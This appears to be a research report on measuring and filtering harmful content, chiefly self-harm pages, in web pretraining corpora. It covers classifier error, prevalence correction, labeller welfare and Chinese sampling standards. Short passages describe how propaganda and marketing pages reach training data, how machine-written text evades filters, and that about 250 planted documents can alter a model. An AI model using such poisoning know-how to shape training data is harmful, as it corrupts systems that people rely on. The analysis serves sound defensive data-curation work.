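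DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda reaches a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

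DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence that Meta did not train on everything in the archive. That may be right, since Meta filters its data. However, models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a page can affect a model that cannot reproduce it. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a page was included in training than that it was excluded.

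A site must also be built so that crawlers can read its text. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, used JavaScript to load the text of many of its pages. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so DFRLab found those pages in the archive without their text. Press releases on the network's sites did not rely on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word.

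Businesses are learning the same techniques for ordinary marketing. Common Crawl has published an article on how marketers use its rankings to get their sites into training data, and it offers a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site. This advice would work as well for a firm that sells dangerous diet pills as for an honest company.

### Machine-written pages

Language models have made it easy to fill a website with text. *Chatbot news network*, an article in WORLD magazine, reports that sites that appear to be machine-written have multiplied and turn up readily in Google searches. WORLD found one that was not yet on the list kept by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The article gives no count of such sites, and it covers false news rather than self-harm.

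Machine-written text is probably harder for these filters to catch than human writing. It is grammatical and predictable, so it should score well on perplexity. Deduplication also works less well on it. C4's rule about repeated sentences keeps one version of the diet post if a hundred people copy it, but if someone asks a model to rewrite the post a hundred times, the versions need not share any three sentences in a row, and all hundred could stay.

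Most commercial assistants would refuse to write self-harm content, but people can run open-weight models without such safeguards. It is unclear how often anyone uses them for this purpose. Google built C4 from pages collected in April 2019, before language models made text easy to mass-produce, so audits of C4 are little help in estimating how many machine-written pages newer corpora contain.

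## How much harmful content there is

Published estimates of the share of harmful pages in web text range from 0.01% to almost 18%. The corpora differ, but most of the spread comes from the detectors and counting methods researchers used. All the large studies used a program to label pages, so their figures measure apparent prevalence, the share of pages the program flagged. The true prevalence, the share of pages that are actually harmful, could be several times lower or higher.

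### Hate detectors and counting rules

Luccioni and Viviano used three detectors to measure hate speech in Common Crawl. HateSonar flagged 4.02% of pages, Delimit 5.24%, and a list of hateful terms 6.38%. The detectors often flagged different pages, even though these percentages are similar. The term list mostly found racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of Delimit's pages were violent pornography. Based on the three percentages alone, the share of pages that at least one detector flagged could be anywhere from 6.4% to 15.6%, and the share that all three flagged could be anywhere from zero to 4.0%.

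The 6.38% figure also depends on how many listed terms a page must contain to be flagged. Luccioni and Viviano required three because they knew that single terms produce many false alarms. Requiring one term would have flagged 17.78% of the same pages, and requiring ten would have flagged 1.16%.

The measured share of harmful documents depends just as much on how a program combines its scores for individual sentences or lines. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, ran a classifier on every sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was. This flagged 5.75% of C4. Meta instead averaged the scores of each document's lines, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that about 0.2% of its English training documents reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a page has 50 lines, of which five are vicious and score 1 while the rest score 0. The first method flags the page,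 but the second gives it an average of 0.1, well below 0.5.

| Text | What triggers a flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | One listed hateful term | 17.78% |
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | Three listed hateful terms | 6.38% |
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | Ten listed hateful terms | 1.16% |
| C4 | One sentence that a classifier calls toxic | 5.75% |
| C4 | One term from a list of offensive words | 0.01% |
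| Llama 2's English data | An average line score of at least 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Gopher's data | A score above 0.5 for a passage of up to 100 tokens | 0.8% |

(Gopher is a 2021 DeepMind model. The figure comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and it counts short passages, not whole documents.)

The one-sentence rule makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000 will wrongly flag about 1% of ten-sentence pages but 18% of 200-sentence ones. This may partly explain why the same audit flagged a larger share of a collection of scientific papers (9.56%) than of C4. The word list flagged 17% of the papers and 0.01% of C4, but this gap doesn't show that the papers are more abusive. C4 had already been filtered with a word list, so a second one was bound to find very little.

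Detectors have improved since then, but they still disagree. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) retrained toxicity classifiers, varying only the random numbers used to start training, and found that the verdict could change for about 30% of texts. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that large language models, too, often disagree markedly about the same text. Error rates can also depend on which group is targeted. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took four language models that did very well on a standard hate speech test and tested them on sentences that differed only in the target group. Two of them missed hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, so a corpus count from either would make misogyny look rarer than it is.

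### Three million pages labelled by GPT-4o

None of these figures covers self-harm. The best source on it is a study by Mendu and colleagues, who took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each page as safe, topical (discussing a harm) or toxic (promoting it).

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
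| Toxic: ideological | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic: any harm** | **4.1%** | **2.1%** | **3.9%** |
| Topical: self-inflicted | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Topical: any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The toxic rows add up to slightly more than their totals, presumably because some pages are toxic for more than one harm. The paper's table is more reliable than its running text, which does not match it. Just after the totals for C4 and FineWeb, the text lists "Toxic label percentages" of 0.45% and 0.29% for the two corpora, but these look like C4's shares for sexual and hateful content. The text also attributes C4's word list to FineWeb, which does not use it.

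C4 has 365 million pages, so the 0.4% that encourage self-harm, extreme dieting or something similar come to about 1.5 million. Rounding alone allows anything from 1.3 to 1.6 million. The 1.6% of FineWeb pages that are toxic would contain 240 billion of its 15 trillion tokens if they are of average length, which is more text than the whole of C4.

Sampling error barely affects these numbers. In a random sample of a million pages, the margin of error on a share of 0.4% is about 0.01 percentage points. Any large error in the figures would come from mislabeled pages.

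Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out that a large sample can still miss small clusters of pages. A forum with 100 pages in C4, for example, has about a three-in-four chance of not appearing in a million-page sample. Instead of sampling, they made a whole corpus searchable by indexing 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 in French, German, Swiss German and Italian. Most searches took milliseconds. Indexing is a good way to find every copy of a known phrase, but someone still has to judge whether the pages that contain it are harmful.

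The GPT-4o figures also cover only English. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026. It found what it calls pollution in many of the corpora, to very different degrees, and the content of the pollution in the snapshots shifted over time. An English percentage from one year is therefore a poor guide to another language or year.

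### Why FineWeb scores above the raw crawl

FineWeb is a cleaned version of Common Crawl, yet toxic self-harm pages make up 1.6% of it, compared with 0.9% of Common Crawl. This can happen when filters remove a larger proportion of other pages. Suppose FineWeb's filters kept 15% of all pages, about the proportion that survived Dolma 3's rules before deduplication. If they kept 27% of the toxic self-harm pages, the share would rise from 0.9% to 1.6% even though nearly three quarters of those pages had been removed.

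Explanations for why self-harm pages would survive filtering better than average are mostly conjecture. Mendu and colleagues sorted the pages by subject and found more news, health, law and social topics in C4 and FineWeb, and more shopping sites in the raw crawl. They use this difference to explain why the cleaned corpora have more topical pages. It may well explain some of the toxic pages too, since people write about dieting and despair in full paragraphs, while quality rules tend to delete product listings.

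But C4 shows the same shift in subjects, and its self-harm share is only 0.4%. So something else must differ between the two corpora. There are several candidates:

- C4's word list may have caught long forum threads about self-harm that contain a swear word.
- C4's line-ending rule would shorten or remove a lot of casual posts. As Penedo and colleagues describe, FineWeb has a much milder rule, which drops a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.
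- C4 comes from a single snapshot, whereas FineWeb can contain a copy of the same page from each of 96, so a modest number of long-lived pages could raise its share.
- GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on FineWeb. It has three times the raw crawl's share of topical self-harm pages, and each one is an opportunity to mistake a recovery guide for encouragement.

FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites could explain only a very small difference in the share of self-harm content. If pornography made up 1% or 2% of pages, removing it would raise the self-harm share from 0.9% to about 0.92%.

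Labelling the same pages before and after each filter would mostly settle how filtering affects the share of self-harm pages. Until somebody does that, the evidence seems strong enough to conclude that ordinary cleaning does not reliably reduce that share, but not that FineWeb's filters keep self-harm pages at a higher rate than other pages.

### How reliable the labels are

Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a detector of harmful content on the 491 pages that their two experts had labelled. They measured its recall, the share of truly harmful pages that it flagged, and its precision, the share of flagged pages that were truly harmful. For toxic self-inflicted harm, recall was 0.83 and precision was 0.59, the lowest precision of the five harms.

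The set has only 12 toxic self-harm pages, so the precision and recall imply that GPT-4o found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 other pages. Because these counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.36 to 0.78 for precision and 0.55 to 0.95 for recall.

If both figures held for the whole of C4, the estimate of 1.5 million pages would fall to about a million (1.46 million × 0.59 / 0.83). That is a reasonable guess, but precision depends heavily on the mix of pages, and the test pages were not a random sample of the web. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 7 of the 479 test pages without toxic self-harm content, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 1.5% of C4, but it flagged only 0.4%, so its error rate on ordinary pages must be much lower than on the test pages. Nobody knows how much lower.

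The choice of model also matters a lot. Mendu and colleagues gave the same instructions to three other models and measured recall for toxic pages of all kinds. GPT-4o found 79% of them, Google's Gemini 2 Flash 55%, Google's smaller Gemma 2 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 3%. The comparison favors GPT-4o because the researchers had tuned the instructions for it, and all four models are now old. Still, a team using the R1 model would have reported that toxic pages were very rare.

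### Why rare pages are hard to count

Mendu and colleagues also trained HarmFormer, a smaller classifier that is cheap enough to run on a whole corpus. For toxic self-inflicted harm, its precision and recall were both 0.88, compared with GPT-4o's 0.59, but HarmFormer's test was easier. GPT-4o had supplied the correct answers, so any of its mistakes that HarmFormer copied counted as correct, and the researchers had removed most of the safe pages. The notes to *SafeC4*, a Hugging Face dataset that pairs C4 pages with HarmFormer's scores, advise users to treat the scores as probabilistic estimates and to check them before acting on them.

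Safe pages matter because there are so many of them. Take a million pages of which 4,000 are harmful, which is C4's 0.4%. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless page in 100. (The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

- Of the 4,000 harmful pages, it flags 0.88 × 4,000 = 3,520.
- Of the 996,000 harmless pages, it flags 0.01 × 996,000 = 9,960.
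- It flags 13,480 pages in total, so its precision is 3,520 / 13,480, or 26%.
- The apparent prevalence is 13,480 / 1,000,000, or 1.35%, more than three times the truth.

This classifier labels 99% of pages correctly, but almost three quarters of the pages it flags are harmless. Counting its flags would give a prevalence of 1% even for a corpus with no harmful pages.

The false positive rate has to be tiny before the problem goes away:

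| False positive rate | Pages wrongly flagged | Precision | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,960 | 26% | 1.35% |
| 0.1% | 996 | 78% | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 97% | 0.36% |

In the last row the count is too low, because the classifier still misses 480 harmful pages and has few false alarms to offset them. In the middle row the two kinds of error roughly cancel out, so a count can be nearly right even when a fifth of the flags are wrong.

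### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. Let π be the true prevalence, p the apparent prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Flags come from harmful pages at the rate r and from harmless pages at the rate f, so

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

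*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula in the medical vocabulary, where recall is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity. For the example above,

π = (0.01348 − 0.01) / (0.88 − 0.01) = 0.004

which recovers the true 0.4%.

This works perfectly because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice someone has to estimate them, and the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate, f. If f is really 1% but the analyst estimates 0.9%, the corrected prevalence is 0.51%; if the analyst estimates 1.1%, it is 0.29%. An error in recall changes the result much less. Using 0.78 when the true recall is 0.88 gives 0.45%.

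Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless pages with reliable labels. Mendu and colleagues had fewer than 500 pages of all kinds.

The formula can also give a negative estimate. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, this happens when the apparent prevalence is lower than the assumed false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets such results to zero. For C4, GPT-4o's apparent prevalence of 0.4% and the error rates from the 491 test pages give an estimate of minus 1.3% for the true prevalence of toxic self-harm pages, because the test pages do not resemble C4. According to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction helps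 only when the labelled examples represent the target and are numerous enough. The result also becomes unstable when the detector is weak, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), because the formula divides by r − f, which is then close to zero.

Another approach is to run the detector on the corpus itself and then check two random samples, one of flagged pages and one of unflagged pages. If m is the share of unflagged pages that are harmful, then

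π = p × precision + (1 − p) × m

In the example, the first term is 0.35% and the second is 0.05%. This method avoids the mismatch between test pages and corpus, and checking the flagged pages takes fairly little work. Checking the unflagged sample takes more, because m is so small that most checks find nothing.

### An audit of a real classifier

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues did the first half of such a check on a classifier that other developers can download. They needed to find harmful documents so they could add short moral reflections to them during training. They ran Maini and colleagues' classifier, which scores text from 0 to 5, on a large random sample of the Dolma 3 training mix, about 1.15 trillion tokens.

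| Score | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 77.4% |
| 1 (minimal) | 9.7% |
| 2 (mild) | 8.2% |
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% |

Documents that scored 3 or more counted as harmful, and they made up 4.7% of documents after duplicates were removed. This is close to the 4.1% that GPT-4o flagged in Common Crawl, but the similarity does not necessarily confirm either figure.

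Minder and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic, rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had labeled severe, Claude rated 2.7% (roughly 26) as severe and 61% as benign, with a score of 0 or 1. The classifier typically made mistakes on records of who owns a web address, lists of keywords about pirated files, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

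These errors look quite different from the difficult cases that experts argue about. A safety data sheet at least mentions poisoning and burns, but an ownership record is not about any harm at all. One plausible reason is that Maini and colleagues trained the classifier mostly on ordinary web pages, along with abusive comments and posts, so it had probably seen few documents of these kinds. They also tuned it to miss as little as possible, at the cost of more false alarms. The language models they tried for the same job made some odd mistakes too. One gave a score of 4 to a student's project for motorised sunglasses, on the grounds that it suggested self-harm. (The article opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire.)

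Claude also gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3 and to 98% of those it had scored 4. Combined with the table, these results give a rough range for the share of the corpus that Claude would score 3 or higher. At least 15% of the 3s, 2% of the 4s and 2.7% of the 5s would stay at 3 or above, which makes about 0.45% of the corpus. At most, all of the 4s and 39% of the 5s could also score 3 or more, for a total of about 1.8%. So by Claude's standard, somewhere between a tenth and two fifths of the flagged documents were harmful, and most of the 4.7% were false alarms.

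The drop is larger for the worst documents. The classifier rated 1.0% of the corpus as severe, but the estimate based on Claude's labels is about 0.04%. That estimate includes the three documents that Claude moved up to severe from a sample of 1,000 that the classifier had scored 3 or 4.

Claude may be too lenient, and a second model's opinion is weaker evidence than careful human labels, but leniency is unlikely to explain the ownership records. The low precision did little harm to the project, where a false alarm only gave a harmless document an unnecessary reflection. Deleting documents based on the same flags would remove a lot of good text. Treating the 4.7% as a measurement of harmful content would overstate the amount by a factor of roughly three to ten, judging only by the flagged documents.

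The audit did not cover the 95.3% of documents that scored below 3, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. If one unflagged document in 2,000 were severe, there would be more severe documents among the unflagged than among the flagged. Estimating a rate that low to within 25% of its true value would take about 120,000 reliably labeled documents. A strong model could label that many cheaply, but if it wrongly called one harmless document in 2,000 severe, the estimate would double.

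## Why people cannot vet the corpus by reading it

The simplest way to keep harmful pages out of a corpus would be for people to read and approve every page before training. As far as outsiders can tell, no developer of a large web corpus does this. The usual explanation is that there is too much text, which is true, although some kinds of partial reading are practical. The difficulty of judging some pages, the effect of the work on readers, and the law also limit what reading can achieve.

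### The number of pages

A reader who spends one minute on each page and works 2,000 hours a year can read 120,000 pages a year. At that rate, the 365 million pages of C4 would take about 3,000 person-years, and the 18.71 billion raw documents that Held describes for the Marin project would take about 156,000. Removing duplicates from the Marin documents first would save about 19,000 person-years.

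One minute per page is optimistic, because the average C4 page has about 430 tokens and most adults would need nearly two minutes to read that many words. People who judge harmful text for a living seem to take longer still. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three workers who labelled passages for OpenAI in Kenya said their employer, an outsourcing firm called Sama, expected them to get through 150 to 250 in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, much like ordinary web pages.

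| Pace | Minutes per page | C4 (person-years) | Marin's raw documents (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page a minute | 1 | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 250 a shift | 2.2 | 6,600 | 337,000 |
| 150 a shift | 3.6 | 11,000 | 561,000 |
| 70 a shift | 7.7 | 23,500 | 1.2 million |

At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, reading C4 would cost about $76 million if each page took a minute, and nearly $590 million if each reader finished 70 pages a shift. Google could have afforded the lower sum, but C4 was a side product of a nine-engineer project, and hiring and training 3,000 readers for a year would have been a much bigger job than the rest of the work. By the time they finished, the text, which was scraped in April 2019, would have been at least a year old. Cost and delay therefore rule out reading C4, and current corpora are too large to read at all. Even 10,000 people would need more than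 15 years to read Marin's documents.

The web also keeps growing. Common Crawl's November 2026 snapshot contained 767.9 million addresses that the crawler had never visited. If a snapshot like that came out every month, reading only the pages at new addresses would take about 77,000 full-time readers.

A person can recognise a recipe or a list of spare parts in a few seconds, so most pages may not need a full minute. At five seconds a page, C4 would take about 250 person-years, which is expensive but conceivable, and Marin's documents would take 13,000. But a five-second look catches only pages that look bad, so it would probably miss the friendly blog post about willpower and eating very little.

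A better objection is that a program could pick out the suspicious pages and people could read only those. GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of its C4 sample as toxic for at least one harm. The same share of the whole corpus would be about 7.7 million pages, or 64 person-years of reading. A large company could pay for that, and it may be the best use of human readers at this scale. But the program would then be doing most of the vetting, because nobody would see a harmful page that it missed. (A language model can also do all of the reading, for a price, but then no person has approved anything.)

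### Pages that one reader cannot settle

The one-minute estimate also assumes that the reader knows how to label each text. In March 2022 a Sama worker was labelling an erotic story that begins with a rape and later becomes ambiguous about consent. According to Perrigo, the worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, but the document that records the question contains no answer.

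Researchers usually handle hard cases by having two people judge the same text separately and then agree on a label. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, did this to set a standard for labelling old books and newspapers. They did it for only 10 or 15 passages (the paper gives both numbers), then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to label two million.

Mendu and colleagues' two experts probably disagreed on about 15% of their test pages. If two readers applied the full procedure to C4, spending a minute each on every page and then discussing 15% of the pages together for five minutes, each page would take an average of 3.5 minutes of working time, and the whole corpus would take about 10,600 person-years. The 15% rate is surely too high for ordinary web pages, because the test set was unusually difficult, but the second reading alone doubles the work.

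Sending only the doubtful pages to a second reader would save a great deal of time and work well for pages that the first reader finds confusing, but it would miss pages that the first reader misjudges with confidence. For example, someone who has never come across the coded language of pro-anorexia forums may see no reason to doubt a page that uses it.

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires someone other than the labeller to review each item that a provider labels for safety training. This rule applies to the relatively small sets of examples that teach a model to respond safely, and it would be unworkable for a pretraining corpus. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024),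 also directed providers to give labellers "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, but the labelling section of the 2025 standard has no such clause.

Disagreement between people is a problem for every method. Classifiers learn from labels supplied by people or other models, so uncertainty in those labels affects them too. Hard pages are therefore a weak reason to prefer machines to human readers, but a better reason not to treat a corpus as clean just because people have read it. If GPT-4o's labels for C4 are roughly right and readers missed one toxic page in 20, about 380,000 toxic pages would remain even after people had read every page.

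### What the work does to readers

Perrigo's investigation for *TIME* is the best-known account of people reading harmful text for an AI company. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent the outsourcing firm Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture, suicide and self-harm in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT. It said the work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

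About three dozen people did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. According to documents and payslips Perrigo reviewed, they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

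Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022 and delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

Four interviews cannot show how common such injuries are, but disputes over similar work in Kenya have continued. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports on a lawsuit seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama for each former moderator. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after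 it failed to keep a Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November it was liquidating, and it blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors obtained by Perrigo (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Ngugi (2026) covered the moderators' claims again a week later in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

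Most of these cases concern social media moderation, which includes images and video, so they are only indirect evidence about reading web pages. But there are also disputes over labelling for AI. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans still do underpaid labelling and moderation work, and that the Data Labelers Association is organising against the conditions.

Reading a random sample of the web would be much milder than what Sama's workers did, because OpenAI's passages were chosen for being terrible. If 2.1% of C4's pages are toxic, someone who read 480 random pages in an eight-hour day would see about ten toxic ones, of which perhaps two would encourage self-harm, extreme dieting or something similar. Many people could probably tolerate that, although it adds up to about 2,500 toxic pages a year.

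Reading only the pages flagged by a program would put readers in a situation much closer to that of the Sama workers. The 64 people who spent a year checking C4's flagged pages would read almost nothing else. Higher pay, short shifts, a real right to refuse and good counselling would all help, and developers need some human labels whatever method they choose. The harm to readers is therefore a reason to ask for as few labels as possible, under decent conditions. It counts most heavily against reading only flagged pages, which is the affordable option.

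### Material that people may not look at

In many countries, possessing or even deliberately viewing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a developer cannot simply ask staff to look for them. Perrigo reports that in a separate pilot project, Sama sent OpenAI 1,400 images, and a billing document put some of them in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, so it could not confirm whether the batch contained any. Sama ended the pilot and gave notice on all its remaining work for OpenAI.

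Researchers have found links to child sexual abuse images in a training dataset without looking through it by eye. The dataset, LAION-5B, contains more than five billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl data and released it in March 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to such images in the dataset, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

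The researchers relied on digital fingerprints. A program turns an image into a short code that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or compresses the image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of codes for known abuse images. When the code of an image from the dataset matches one on a list, a researcher can identify the image without opening it.

LAION withdrew the dataset, which had been public for 21 months, along with a smaller one called LAION-400M. Developers had already used the larger dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

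Checking links by hand would have been almost useless, even if it had been legal. The suspected links made up about one entry in 1.5 million, so a person who opened 3,000 links at random would have had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of finding any.

Fingerprints solve the legal problem only for images that somebody has already identified. They work less well for text, because rewording a page changes its fingerprint completely. But the legal problem is smaller for text, because laws on written material are generally looser than laws on images. A pro-anorexia page, for example, is usually legal to read. For most of a text corpus, the volume of material is a much bigger obstacle to vetting than the law.

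### Reading a sample

People cannot read the whole corpus, but they can read a random sample of it. This takes little work and is the best way to check a program's results. However, a sample with no harmful pages can still come from a corpus that contains many.

Let π be the share of harmful pages in the corpus. The probability that a random sample of n pages contains none of them is (1 − π)ⁿ. To find the largest π that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that probability to 5%:

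(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − π) = −3.0, and for small π, ln(1 − π) is very close to −π. So

π ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a reader who finds no harmful page among 3,000 can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.1%. In C4, 0.1% is 365,000 pages.

| Pages read, all of them harmless | Time at a minute each | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful pages C4 could still contain |
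|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 0.1% | 365,000 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 0.01% | 36,500 |
| 300,000 | 2.5 person-years | 0.001% | 3,650 |
| 3,000,000 | 25 person-years | 0.0001% | 365 |

Making the confidence bound ten times smaller requires ten times as much reading. To be 95% sure that C4 contains no harmful page, people would have to read 95% of it. The rule also assumes that readers recognise every harmful page they see.

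If GPT-4o's reported rate of 0.4% for toxic self-harm content is right, a sample of 3,000 C4 pages would contain about 12 such pages. Finding 12 in 50 hours of work would give a useful estimate of the true share, between about 0.2% and 0.7%. But deleting them would do almost nothing to clean the corpus, because about 1.5 million others would remain.

Rare pages can matter, too. Researchers found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents can be enough to change how a model behaves. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of 250 such pages in C4, people would have to read about 4.4 million pages, which would take 36 person-years. On average, they would find three of the 250 and miss the rest.

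### China's 4,000-item check

A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 includes manual sampling of training data. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor randomly selects at least 4,000 items and checks them by hand. At least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information. A second check uses keywords or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. Both checks appear in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

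One person could check a sample of 4,000 pages in less than two weeks, at a minute per page. But a corpus passes with up to 160 bad pages in the sample (4%), and a result of exactly 160 is compatible with a true share of 3.4% to 4.6%. Four per cent of C4 is 14.6 million pages, and 4% of Marin's raw documents is about 750 million. The sample estimates the percentage equally precisely for both corpora, but the same percentage allows about 50 times as many bad documents in Marin.

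GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of C4, 3.9% of FineWeb and 4.1% of raw, uncleaned Common Crawl as toxic. At those shares, C4 would easily meet the pass mark, FineWeb would meet it about two times in three, and Common Crawl would meet it about two times in five.

That comparison shows only how lenient the arithmetic is, because the Chinese list of prohibited content is much broader than Mendu and colleagues' five harms. It covers 29 kinds of content, including harm to the national image, unauthorised use of personal information and copyright infringement. An assessor who applied the copyright item strictly could fail almost any web corpus. The list also includes endangering others' physical or mental health, which would presumably cover pages that encourage starvation.

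The machine check looks harder to pass, and C4 would narrowly fail it by GPT-4o's labels. But the result depends on the detector, and a provider whose detector misses most harmful pages will report a high pass rate. The manual sample is useful mainly for checking the detector. A corpus that passes both checks is probably not full of the worst material, but it could still contain millions of pages that encourage self-harm.

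### Approving sites instead of pages

C4 comes from about 15.7 million websites. At a minute each, a team could look at all of them in roughly 130 person-years, less than a twentieth of the time it would take to read the pages. A quick look is enough to judge some sites, such as a forum whose front page welcomes people who want to starve themselves.

Under China's standard, providers also accept or reject each source as a whole. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China require them to sample a source before and after collecting from it, and to reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. TC260 had set the same limit in 2024.

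Rules like this work poorly on large platforms, which mix good and bad pages. A blogging platform with a million posts, 0.4% of which encourage self-harm, would fall far below the 5% limit, so the rule would keep all 4,000 harmful posts. A personal site with 20 pages, two of them harmful, would be at 10%, so the rule would also remove its 18 harmless pages, perhaps including the author's account of recovering. Lowering the limit below 0.4% would remove the platform's harmful posts, but also its 996,000 harmless ones.

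Measuring the share of harmful pages on each site is also hard. By the rule of three, a reader needs about 60 harmless pages in a row to be confident that less than 5% of a site's pages are harmful. C4 averages 23 pages per site, so on most sites the reader would run out of pages first. Applying the 5% rule properly to every site would mean reading nearly the whole corpus.

The Chinese standard has a convenient way around this, because it also counts an entire open-source dataset as a single source. The Marin project uses 152 datasets. Sixty pages from each would be 9,120 pages, which one person could read in a month. A provider could satisfy the 5% rule that way and learn almost nothing about any particular site, let alone any particular page. (The standard does separately require providers to filter all training data.)

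Reviewing sites makes most sense for those devoted to harmful content, which people can reject, and for the largest, which they can check more carefully. But the 1,000 largest sites in C4 supply only 8% of its tokens, and much of the rest comes from small sites that nobody would think to inspect.

### Using only chosen sources

A developer could train only on curated collections, such as library archives, textbooks and scientific papers. This would exclude most pro-anorexia forums.

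Text selected by librarians can still be harmful. Arnett and colleagues studied Common Corpus, a very large collection of public domain text, most of it from books and periodicals of the 18th and 19th centuries. They took two million passages from 13 of its datasets in nine languages and used Llama 3.1 to score each one from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, based on race or origin, sex, religion and disability. A score of 3 meant the passage openly promoted hatred, called for violence or argued persuasively for a stereotype. Between 0 and 3% of passages received a 3, depending on the dataset. In the categories other than violence, less than 5% generally scored above 0.

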